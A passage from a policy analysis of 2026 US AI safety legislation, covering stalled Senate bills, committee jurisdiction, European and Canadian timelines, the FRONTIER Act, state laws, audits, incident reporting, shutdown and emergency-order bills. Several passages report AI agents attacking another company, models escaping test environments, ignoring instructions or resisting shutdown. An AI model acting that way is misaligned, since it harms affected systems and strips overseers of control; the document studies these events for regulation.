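Senator Warner made the second request, for his AI safety bill, on 29 September, and Cruz blocked it. Warner wanted Congress to pass safety standards by the end of the year. In an interview two weeks earlier, reported in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, he had declined to back a rival bill that Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating, because much of it dealt with reporting incidents after they happened.

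That rival bill was supposed to go through committee. On 10 September, sources called it the only viable option before 2027, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). John Thune, the Republican majority leader, also supported it. But on the morning of Warner's request, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, said any markup would have to wait until the session after the election. The same day, Johnson promised "steady hands" on AI but no legislation, according to *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (Roll Call, 2026).

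Within a day, Senator Cruz, who chairs the committee, said the committee route was stuck and also blocked the faster way around it. He will lose the chair when Democrats take over in January, but he will keep the power to object.

Failed requests still have some use, because they take only a few minutes and force an opponent to object in public. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner plans to continue, and that the Senate passed two of his other bills, one on health care cybersecurity and one on customer service at the tax agency.

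### A select committee or a joint one

Because AI falls under so many committees, some members of Congress want a single committee to cover all of it. Van Hollen backed a joint committee, which would have members from both chambers, and Jeffries has not ruled out a select committee in the House alone.

Such a committee's powers depend on the resolution that creates it. If it can only hold hearings and write reports, it will resemble Schumer's forums, but with better public access. The European Parliament had a special committee of this kind, which studied AI from 2020 to 2022. It couldn't amend the EU's AI bill, and Parliament adopted the committee's report more than a year after the bill appeared.

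A committee that can approve bills would solve more of the problem. Its members could write one set of definitions and weigh safety rules against preemption, and no second committee would have to act. House rules allow the speaker, with the House's approval, to send a bill to a temporary committee made up of members from the committees concerned. Speaker Tip O'Neill did this in 1977 with President Carter's energy plan. The standing committees wrote their parts by a deadline in July, the temporary committee combined them, and the House passed the package on 5 August, less than four months after Carter proposed it. But the Senate broke the plan into separate bills, and Carter did not sign the last of them until November 1978.

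A joint committee could reduce that kind of disagreement between the chambers. The closest precedent is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which from 1946 could write nuclear legislation and report it to both chambers. It built up expertise, but critics came to see it as too close to the industry and the agency it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977. Putting all AI bills in one committee would carry the same risk. Lobbyists would have fewer members to persuade, and the members who wanted seats might be those already most friendly or most hostile to the industry.

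Committee leaders resist a new AI committee mainly because it would take some of their jurisdiction and the influence that comes with it. Lobbyists have to deal with the chair who controls their subject. The loss would come just as Democrats who have waited years to chair a committee are about to do so.

They also have a fair argument on the merits. Someone who has spent a decade on drug law is better placed to judge AI in medicine than a new committee is, and Energy and Commerce already has experienced staff, while a new committee would need months to hire its own. A new committee also wouldn't change the Senate's 60-vote requirement or the president's veto, which are bigger obstacles to a strong bill.

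The House has a simpler remedy, because the speaker can already set a time limit when referring a bill to a committee. Jeffries could give the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee 90 days to consider the next frontier bill, with both working at the same time. Each committee would keep its jurisdiction but could no longer kill the bill by ignoring it. He would have to enforce the deadline against his own chairs, which may be why speakers rarely use this power on major bills that their chairs dislike.

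### Timetables in Europe and Canada

Other legislatures have also been slow:

| Measure | First text | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | June 2024 | Law on 19 May 2025 | 11 months |
| Great American AI Act and FRONTIER Act (US) | June 2026 | No law by early December 2026 | 6 months so far |
| AI Act (EU) | 21 April 2021 | In force on 1 August 2024 | 39 months |
| Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Canada) | 16 June 2022 | Died on 6 January 2025 | Almost 31 months |

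The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Committees in the European Parliament argued until December over which should lead, and the internal market and civil liberties committees ended up sharing the job. The member governments agreed on their position in December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, after a final round of talks that took more than 36 hours over three days.

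One large benefit of the slow pace was that the EU had time to add rules for general-purpose models. The 2021 proposal contained no specific rules for them. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, while the bill was still under negotiation, and the final law includes a chapter on such models. A law finished in a year would have largely missed the systems legislators now worry about most.

A law's requirements and penalties can also take effect after the law enters into force. The EU's bans on certain uses of AI applied from February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The Commission's power to fine the developers of those models was set to start only in August 2026, more than five years after the law was proposed.

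The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, have been delayed further. Most were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law took effect about eight months later, on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The original rules had taken more than three years to write. Most high-risk uses now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028.

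A bill can run out of time even when the government supports it, as Canada's did. The government put its AI rules in the same bill as a rewrite of privacy law. The House of Commons took ten months to send the bill to its industry committee, which didn't begin hearings until September 2023, 15 months after the bill was introduced. The minister then proposed extensive changes to the AI part. When the committee began voting on the text clause by clause in April 2024, it started with privacy. It had not finished when Parliament's session ended on 6 January 2025 at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request, which killed the bill.

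An American sponsor who combines AI safety with another difficult subject may attract supporters, but the safety rules then have to wait until the other subject is settled.

### What the time adds and what it wastes

Committees can add expertise to legislation. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce held 18 hearings with 81 expert witnesses on permits for energy and construction projects during the Congress that began in January 2025, according to its *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Floor Remarks on Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026). But that work took most of two years, and on 1 December 2026 the House was considering a Senate version with provisions that the committee's chair had questioned.

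Expertise on AI is scarcer. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reports that Senate staff could use three ordinary chatbots but not the agents that companies use to write code and complete tasks on their own. Senate officials kept agents out for security reasons, since an agent with access to a senator's files could leak them. But it is harder to write rules for agents without having used one. A committee could let staff try them on separate computers with no Senate data.

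The evidence for amendment is better. Critics of the June 2026 draft got narrower preemption and stronger audits within seven weeks, and Europe's legislators added a class of models to their draft. Neither change took years, and both happened because the text was public and people with different interests could get it changed before a final vote.

Durable support is harder to judge. Trump could revoke Biden's executive order on AI by himself, whereas repealing a statute would have required another act of Congress. But broad support at passage doesn't guarantee that legislators will leave a law unchanged. The European Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and about 28 months later the EU had postponed some of the Act's main duties.

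These bills spent much of their time waiting. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors revised their draft in seven weeks, and the bill then spent more than four months in committee. Canada's bill waited 15 months for its first committee hearing, and a dispute over which committee should lead delayed Europe's by more than seven months. Legislators could shorten these delays by setting deadlines and deciding jurisdiction early, while keeping the hearings and amendments that improve a bill.

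## What committee bills require in place of a license or a pause

Most AI safety bills in congressional committees would let developers train and release models without asking permission. Developers would instead have to explain how they manage risk, report accidents and let outsiders examine their work. A few bills would also let officials stop a dangerous model. Some of these duties already exist in state and European law, and the leading companies have voluntarily accepted weaker versions.

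### What companies have agreed to

In early June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to submit advanced models for a cybersecurity review before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. A developer can decline. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the government was using opaque standards to judge national security risk and had responded haphazardly to models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators are political opponents of the administration, but they are right that opaque standards are a weakness. Without published standards, a developer can't tell what would satisfy the reviewers, and officials can pressure a company without having to justify themselves in court.

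On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but nobody can enforce it in court. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a false claim of compliance as deception, but a company that openly withdrew would break no law.

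Both arrangements are voluntary, so they impose no costs on small developers and offer no protection against a company that doesn't want to take part.

### Published safety plans

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would turn some of these promises into legal duties that increase with a developer's size:

- Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a short report with each new model and report serious incidents.
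- A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also publish a safety plan, hire an auditor every year and register with the government.
- A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years, would also need continuing assessment by a federally licensed organization.

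A large developer would have to publish its plan within a year of enactment or within 90 days of becoming large, whichever is later, and follow it. The plan would have to explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and protects the model's weights. Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately, and a court could order the company to comply.

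A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for the plans within 180 days. These rules would be stricter than California's SB 53, which does not prescribe particular standards, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). A California developer can therefore comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

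The FRONTIER Act treats a company as a large developer only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending limits. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on training before selling anything would therefore be exempt from the safety plan and the audit. Anthropic's proposal would include that laboratory because it covers any company that exceeds either of its limits.

The under secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, and so couldn't extend the law to developers that used more efficient training to build equally dangerous models with less computation.

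Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, says it covers only a handful of companies and spares startups (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte). That is mostly true, but the compute count includes the original training run as well as later modifications, so a startup that fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model could arguably count as a frontier developer. It would then have to file the short report and incident reports, a modest burden if the startup knows about the requirement.

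### State and European laws

California, New York and the European Union already have laws with similar duties:

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan, and report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
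| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Publish and follow a safety plan, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10^25 operations | Document the model and, above the threshold, test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025, with fines due to start a year later |

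The version of New York's law described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) covered developers that spent over $100 million on computing and defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 brought the law's thresholds into line with California's. A developer that changes its plan must publish the new version and justify the changes within 30 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*.

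New York also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act's ban is narrower and covers only knowing falsehoods in the report published with each model.

The EU's duties apply to more companies. Developers of general-purpose models must give technical information to businesses that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission can examine the model itself and, if necessary, have it restricted or withdrawn from the market. EU fines are also much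 larger, at up to 3% of revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists Illinois's frontier law, SB 315, with the California and New York laws as the kind of statute the FRONTIER Act is meant to displace. The preemption clause has headings on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but it would also stop states from requiring "certification" or "other approval" before a developer trains or releases a model, if the requirement's purpose was to reduce catastrophic risk. As introduced, the bill would therefore probably prevent any state from licensing frontier models, though Trahan's rewrite might not.

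### Incident reports

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a serious incident to the under secretary once it had good reason to believe one had happened. If people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. California has the same 24-hour rule but otherwise allows 15 days. Large developers would also have to summarize the risks from their internal use of models every three months.

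The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, explains that New York counts unauthorized access to a model's weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Unlike that rule, the FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report stolen weights even if the thief hadn't yet used them. This is much better because the government would hear about the theft while it could still warn likely targets. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", which is also reportable, so companies could disagree about whether an agent that briefly ignored its instructions qualified.

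The under secretary would have to review every developer's report. Officials couldn't stop a model on the basis of a report alone, but a report could lead to an extra assessment of a very large developer or to an emergency order. Under both the federal bill and New York's law, yearly summaries of incidents would go to the public or Congress from January 2028, without naming the companies. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that the reports themselves are exempt from New York's public records law.

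A small developer with no incidents would pay little beyond the cost of monitoring its models. Warner complained to Reuters that reports come too late. That is a fair objection for irreversible harm, but reports of near misses can help prevent such harm. His Secure AI Development Act would make testing compulsory and incident reporting voluntary, according to a July announcement by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026).

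### Whistleblower protection

Employees may know about a danger that their company hasn't reported. If an employee who works on catastrophic risks warns the authorities about one, SB 53 prohibits the developer from punishing them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting such risks and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer on an unrelated team who noticed a problem might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

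The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. It would let any member of the public, including an employee, report an incident confidentially, but it wouldn't stop the company from firing an employee for doing so. California's whistleblower protection would probably survive preemption, since the federal bill targets state rules about disclosures made by a developer, not by its employees.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and won a House seat in November, wants federal whistleblower protections, according to Crowell & Moring. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a separate whistleblower bill in 2025. Adding such protections to the FRONTIER Act would cost small developers almost nothing. But employees can't report a danger that nobody inside the company has noticed, and those who own valuable shares may still stay quiet.

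### Outside audits

The FRONTIER Act provides for two kinds of audit. Each year, an outside auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own safety plan. The developer could pay the auditor but could not make payment depend on a favorable result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would then have 30 days to publish the report, with sensitive details removed.

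For a very large developer, a licensed organization would also judge whether the plan was good enough. It would report at least every six months, and the developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommendations. The bill doesn't clearly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

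The standard for that judgment is weaker than it looks, because risk reduction is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, a 2% chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe is an expected loss of $1 trillion. Suppose the model's benefits were worth $1.2 trillion and the developer could halve the risk for $1 billion. On a literal reading, the model would pass without that precaution, even though the precaution would reduce the expected loss by $500 billion.

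The assessments could also start late. The duty takes effect a year after Commerce licenses the first organization with room for a client, so it would never begin if no organization qualified. If officials took the full 180 days to write the rules, developers wouldn't need an assessor for about 18 months, even if Commerce licensed one the day the rules were finished. At a doubling every four months, time horizons would grow about 23-fold by then.

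A licensed organization would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless it had committed willful misconduct. This might persuade more evaluators to apply, but it would also remove one reason to be careful. The main penalty for bad work would be losing the license.

Audits take up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If an audit cost $2 million, a developer that had just passed the $50 million threshold would spend about 12% of its average annual revenue on it. But that developer would also spend at least $333 million a year on AI, so the audit would be a minor part of its budget.

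### Access before release

Warner wants the government itself to examine models. His Secure AI Development Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights and operating details at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The penalty would be at least $100,000 for each day a noncompliant model stayed available.

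He later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with two other Democratic senators, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*). Cruz blocked the bill in September. *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026) describes it as requiring safety testing before developers release new models.

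Officials who can test a model before its release could use the results to warn hospitals or banks about a new hacking ability, or to ask the developer to fix it. But the right to test a model does not include the right to block its release, so officials would need another power to stop a developer who disagreed with the testers.

The July bill (U.S. Congress, 2026) covers models that show, or "could be modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Unlike a compute threshold, this definition doesn't go out of date as training gets more efficient. But it is very broad, because someone could modify many ordinary open models to help with hacking. A startup with $5 million in annual revenue would owe that much in fines after 50 days at the minimum rate. Warner could reduce this problem by having the government publish a list of covered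 capabilities and exempting models that add nothing to what is already available.

A review tied to release also misses dangers during training and internal use. It would give the government copies of the weights, which creates the same theft risk as the Energy Department program in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

### A duty of care

A duty of care would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, without specifying them. Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar discussed such a duty in September. Under their draft, the commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

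The senators had published no text by 14 September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The details of their bill come from unnamed aides and lobbyists. Reuters couldn't determine what would count as "reasonable", and the senators were still discussing how much power the government would have. Their talks stalled two weeks later.

American negligence law offers one way to fill the gap. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is reasonable if:

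cost of the precaution < fall in the probability of harm × size of the harm

In the example above, the $1 billion precaution would reduce expected losses by $500 billion, so a developer that skipped it would breach its duty. This standard is stricter than the FRONTIER Act's test, which weighs the model's total benefits against its total risk. Congress could improve that bill by requiring developers both to take every precaution that is worth its cost and to show that the model does more good than harm.

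The main advantage of a duty of care is that it can cover new dangers without another act of Congress. But a developer may not learn what the duty required until an official or a judge decides, and a small company can't afford many lawyers to predict the decision. Reuters reported that the draft would cover only the most capable models, which would spare most small companies. A duty of care would do little about a risk that nobody could reasonably foresee.

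Congress could also let victims sue. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. Liability would encourage care without requiring a large agency, but no company could fully pay for a catastrophe whose damage exceeded its assets.

### Shutdown capability

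The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require companies to be able to cut off a user, stop a model from running and shut it down completely. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The homeland security secretary would have 90 days from enactment to write the rules. A company that broke them could be fined up to $2 million a day, but would have 30 days to correct a minor violation.

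The bill applies to companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted or similar service and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The system must have used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. If one of the 2023 chips cost $2 an hour to rent, $100 million would buy about 1.8 × 10^26 operations. At half that price, it would buy twice as many, so more capable models would fall outside the law if chips became cheaper. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, this bill would let officials update the definitions in either direction every year.

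Small developers would pay nothing because the revenue limit excludes them. Large ones can probably already shut down models on their own servers, so the requirement is most useful for making them prepare backups for customers such as hospitals, which can't safely lose an AI system without warning. The bill probably wouldn't cover a company that only published a model's weights or used its models only internally.

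### Emergency orders

Both House bills would let a cabinet secretary stop or restrict a model:

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary |
| Trigger | An imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already happened, such as a model resisting shutdown or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage |
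| Length | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit |
| First appeal | The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to decide | The company has 48 hours to petition, and the secretary has five days to decide |
| Maximum fine | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act before anyone is hurt, which matters most when the harm would be irreversible. An order could cover training and internal use as well as release. It would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by slightly changing and renaming the model. Anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

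The AI Kill Switch Act would allow a shutdown only after an incident. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so that companies can test dangerous behavior without triggering a shutdown. But a test can go wrong and affect real computers, as several did in 2026, so the exclusion should end as soon as a model reaches a system outside the test.

The first order under the FRONTIER Act would be hard to challenge. The secretary could issue it on a preliminary finding and, in an urgent case, without warning. The developer could request a hearing, where the secretary would have to support the order with adequate evidence, but the secretary or an appointed officer would preside. Until the secretary issued a final order, courts could intervene only on constitutional claims. A model could be offline for 135 days before the first renewal.

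The bill is designed this way for speed, but it gives one political appointee a great deal of power over a company. A 45-day order would use up most of the typical seven-week lead at the frontier, and it might bankrupt a small developer with a single product. Congress could let a judge review the first order within a few days while the order stays in force. The secretary could also refuse to act, and the bill gives nobody else the power to issue an order.

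The bill would stop the president from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, except through this procedure. That would protect developers from informal threats, but it could also prevent another agency from responding to the same danger under a different law.

### Licenses and pauses under other names

An emergency order is a pause for one developer. It has a trigger, a time limit and conditions for ending, which Sanders's data-center moratorium mostly lacks. If the commerce secretary issued orders against every leading developer and kept renewing them, they would come close to a moratorium on frontier AI. But the secretary would need separate evidence about each developer's models, so a general fear that AI is advancing too fast wouldn't be enough.

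The Senate draft comes closer to licensing. As Stan describes it, the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. If the draft also required developers to submit models before release, it would differ from ordinary licensing mainly in that developers could release a model unless the government objected, and officials would have to justify a refusal.

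Some provisions that resemble licensing rules require only registration. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement covers only matters such as the company's owners, offices and contacts. The under secretary has no power to refuse a company that has filed accurately and paid the fee. The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, which a company with billions in revenue could easily afford.

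The under secretary could make the minimum requirements for safety plans much more restrictive. If every plan had to bar the release of a model that failed a particular test, a developer whose model failed would have to hold it back or face daily fines and a court order. Congress would then have created something close to a licensing standard without calling it one, and a later under secretary could tighten or relax it by changing the rules.

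## The reasons lawmakers give, and how far they hold

Lawmakers who disagree about AI bills often also disagree about facts, such as whether companies can control their models or whether Congress can repair a weak law later. Events since 2023 provide enough evidence to test many of these claims, but less evidence about lawmakers' motives, because a politician can give a sound reason for a position and hold it for a different one.

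### Acting before it is too late

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley presented their 2023 licensing framework as a way to avoid repeating Congress's mistakes with social media. At a hearing on 12 September that year, Hawley said Congress had "outsourced social media to the biggest corporations in the world" and called the result a disaster. Blumenthal warned that if "we let this horse get out of the barn", AI would be even harder to contain, according to PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI*.

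Blumenthal's argument holds only if Congress regulates a technology less effectively once everyone is using it. The history of social media mostly supports him. The Take It Down Act passed in 2025, long after the big platforms had formed, but it deals with one narrow harm. A broader bipartisan bill on children's safety online has repeatedly stalled, AP reports. Lawmakers have a further reason to act early on AI, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

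William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, drew the opposite conclusion at the same hearing. He said models can travel on a USB drive, so governments "can regulate deployment and use but cannot regulate creation". A finished model is easy to copy, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, many of which Nvidia sells, and officials can find a building that holds them.

Blumenthal's claim therefore holds as a reason to legislate early, but it supports a law on audits or emergency orders just as well as it supports licensing.

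### Testing, and the comparison with other industries

By September 2026 Hawley was asking for a narrower measure. According to Roll Call, he wrote in The Washington Post that models should undergo mandatory testing before deployment for national security reasons. This makes sense if companies' own tests miss dangers that outside testers would catch, but the case would be weak if outsiders kept examining the same systems and finding nothing new.

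Hawley is right that companies shouldn't be the only ones testing their models. Two outside testers, METR and Redwood Research, discovered flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, and Anthropic's own checks failed to reveal how badly its models could behave. But METR and Redwood are private groups, so their success doesn't show that government testers would do as well. And the worst incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing, before the kind of check he wants would take place.

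Other supporters of licensing point to industries that already need permission. Senator Graham cited nuclear power, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, recommended the civil aviation model at the September 2023 hearing. Even Dally thought that an AI model for medical procedures should need a license, though he saw less need for strict rules on one that controlled an apartment's temperature.

These comparisons assume that a regulator can test an AI model for danger about as reliably as it can test an aircraft. They would fail if models often passed the tests and then caused the harms the tests were meant to catch. There is no record of how often this happens with frontier models, which are harder to test than products that stay the same. The comparisons are a good argument for requiring evidence of safety, but they give little reason to expect a new regulator to judge that evidence accurately.

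### Losing control

Senator Sanders has changed his main argument for a pause. On 25 February 2026 he told the Senate that he would propose a moratorium on new data centers "to give democracy a chance to catch up", according to the Congressional Record (2026). He warned that people could lose control of AI, but spent much more of the speech on jobs and the billionaires he expected to profit. He also worried about teenagers who use chatbots for companionship, and about electricity and water.

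In September he put loss of control first. According to Axios, he wrote that if the leaders of AI companies acknowledged that they were losing control, it was "irresponsible for society to allow them to move forward".

Events in 2026 partly support Sanders's warning about control, because developers couldn't reliably predict what their models would do or keep them inside their test environments. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and another of its models reached the internet in September, after weeks of security work. But OpenAI regained control both times, which is very different from the permanent loss of control over the planet that Sanders described in February. He also overstates what company leaders have admitted. Amodei warns of severe attacks by swarms of agents but still thinks developers can build powerful AI safely.

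Sanders makes a stronger case that the danger is real than that a pause would reduce it, because his argument for a pause also assumes that people would use the time well. In February he said a moratorium would provide time to work out how to make AI safe and to protect workers and the environment. The companies' short pauses in 2026 did lead to repairs, but a halt on data centers wouldn't require any.

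He told the Senate that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. That figure was already out of date, as measurements published later in the year put the doubling time at about four months. The faster rate strengthens his complaint that Congress was "way, way behind".

### One step at a time

Senator Young, who helped Schumer run the Senate's AI forums, argued for proceeding gradually. "We don't have to solve all challenges or determine every threat or opportunity now," he said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*, published just before the first forum. The senators planned to identify existing laws that could apply to AI and adapt them where needed. Senator Rounds, another member of the group, expected that "every single year we'll get better".

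Gradual lawmaking works only if Congress keeps passing laws and the damage done in the meantime can be repaired. Schumer predicted in July 2023 that a package would arrive within "months". More than three years later, Congress has acted on intimate images but has passed nothing on frontier models. Schumer had himself warned in June 2023 that "by the time we act, AI will have evolved into something new", according to Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI*.

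Young's approach suits harms such as fake images, where a law that comes late can still help future victims. Waiting can also improve a law, as it did when the EU added rules for general-purpose models. But Young's argument fails for an irreversible catastrophe. Congress also hasn't made the yearly progress that Rounds expected.

### Regulation by sector, in Washington and London

The House task force that Obernolte co-chaired in 2024 favored regulating AI by sector, with existing agencies overseeing it in the fields they already know. For example, the Food and Drug Administration would oversee AI in medical devices, and aviation officials would oversee it in aircraft. This approach assumes that the agencies' powers together cover every serious danger, and it would have a gap if no agency were responsible for preventing one of them.

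The Hugging Face attack is such a case. Hacking is already a crime, but no American agency was responsible for checking OpenAI's precautions before its agents broke into another company. Sector regulation works reasonably well for known uses, as the FDA's approval of hundreds of AI devices suggests, but it doesn't cover the development of frontier models. Obernolte seems to have accepted this limit, since his FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary for AI security with responsibilities across every sector.

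British politicians are having the same argument. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Its ministers have since argued that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use, and have not introduced a frontier AI bill. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator, citing severe risks to human rights.

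Ministers have a reasonable case for regulating AI at the point of use when the harm comes from a known use, such as software that screens job applicants, provided the regulator has enough staff and power. For frontier models, this approach starts too late to prevent accidents in training or internal use. The UK's AI Security Institute tests some models early, but it depends on developers' cooperation. That gap strengthens the committee's case for legislation, but a broad bill would close it only if the new regulator had authority over what developers do before release.

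### Haste, closed drafting and state laws

When Senator Cruz blocked Warner's safety bill on 29 September 2026, he said Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". He also thought the bill gave too much authority to a new safety board and the Commerce Department, and wanted a role for "independent judges".

Cruz's warning about haste assumes that a slower process would produce a better bill, which would be wrong if committees made only trivial changes. The evidence favors him here, because public criticism improved the FRONTIER Act between its draft and its introduction. But those improvements took seven weeks, and Cruz chairs the committee that could have examined Warner's proposal.

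Cruz was also right about closed drafting in this case, since Warner's bill didn't yet have a number when Warner asked the Senate to pass it. But the objection applies equally to Cruz, because his negotiations with Thune and Klobuchar had produced no public text by mid-September, and in 2025 he tried to limit state AI laws through a budget bill.

Cruz's third reason was the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". For frontier safety, a single set of procedures can mostly satisfy every state so far, which undercuts the strongest version of this complaint, that the laws are incompatible. New York has adopted California's size thresholds, and a developer that reported every serious incident within 72 hours would usually meet both states' deadlines. In June, Semafor reported that OpenAI wanted Congress to build on state measures, including Illinois's relatively strong law. OpenAI would have little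 reason to ask for that if the state laws couldn't be combined.

The patchwork is a bigger problem for companies that use AI in many products. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) describes state laws on algorithmic discrimination, workplace surveillance, deepfakes and privacy. Critics of a single national standard say it could weaken stronger state protections. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, warned that preemption would get harder the longer Congress waited. If Jung is right, Cruz's concern about state laws is a reason to move quickly, which conflicts with Cruz's own warning about haste.

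### Trusting the companies

President Trump said technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves "because they're outstanding people." He was answering a reporter's question on the day the White House accord was signed.

Self-regulation by well-led companies would be enough only if they avoided serious accidents and kept their safety promises under pressure. The companies' voluntary pauses support Trump's view. But OpenAI had another escape within weeks of its first pause, and Anthropic weakened its promise to stop if its models outpaced its safeguards. Amodei, who attended the White House lunch that day, has since asked Congress for binding rules. Trump and the executives also acknowledged in the commitment they signed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Self-regulation has fixed some problems, but the record doesn't justify relying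 on it alone.

Senator Brian Schatz, who sponsored Warner's bill, guessed the opposite about the same people, doubting that companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price. The temptation to put the share price first is real, though Anthropic's November delay didn't seem to hurt its shares. Whichever man is right, a law has an advantage over a promise because inspectors can check a company's conduct without knowing its motives.

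Trump has also said that AI will be "more good than bad", according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. He may well be right, but that wouldn't make precautions unnecessary. In the same article, Speaker Johnson says that rushing to regulate AI in an emergency session would make the US lose the race to China. A long pause could use up much of the American lead, but a duty to report incidents would take developers almost no time.

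### Newsom's two decisions

Governor Gavin Newsom's decisions on two California frontier AI bills offer an unusually good test of a politician's stated reasons. He vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and both applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

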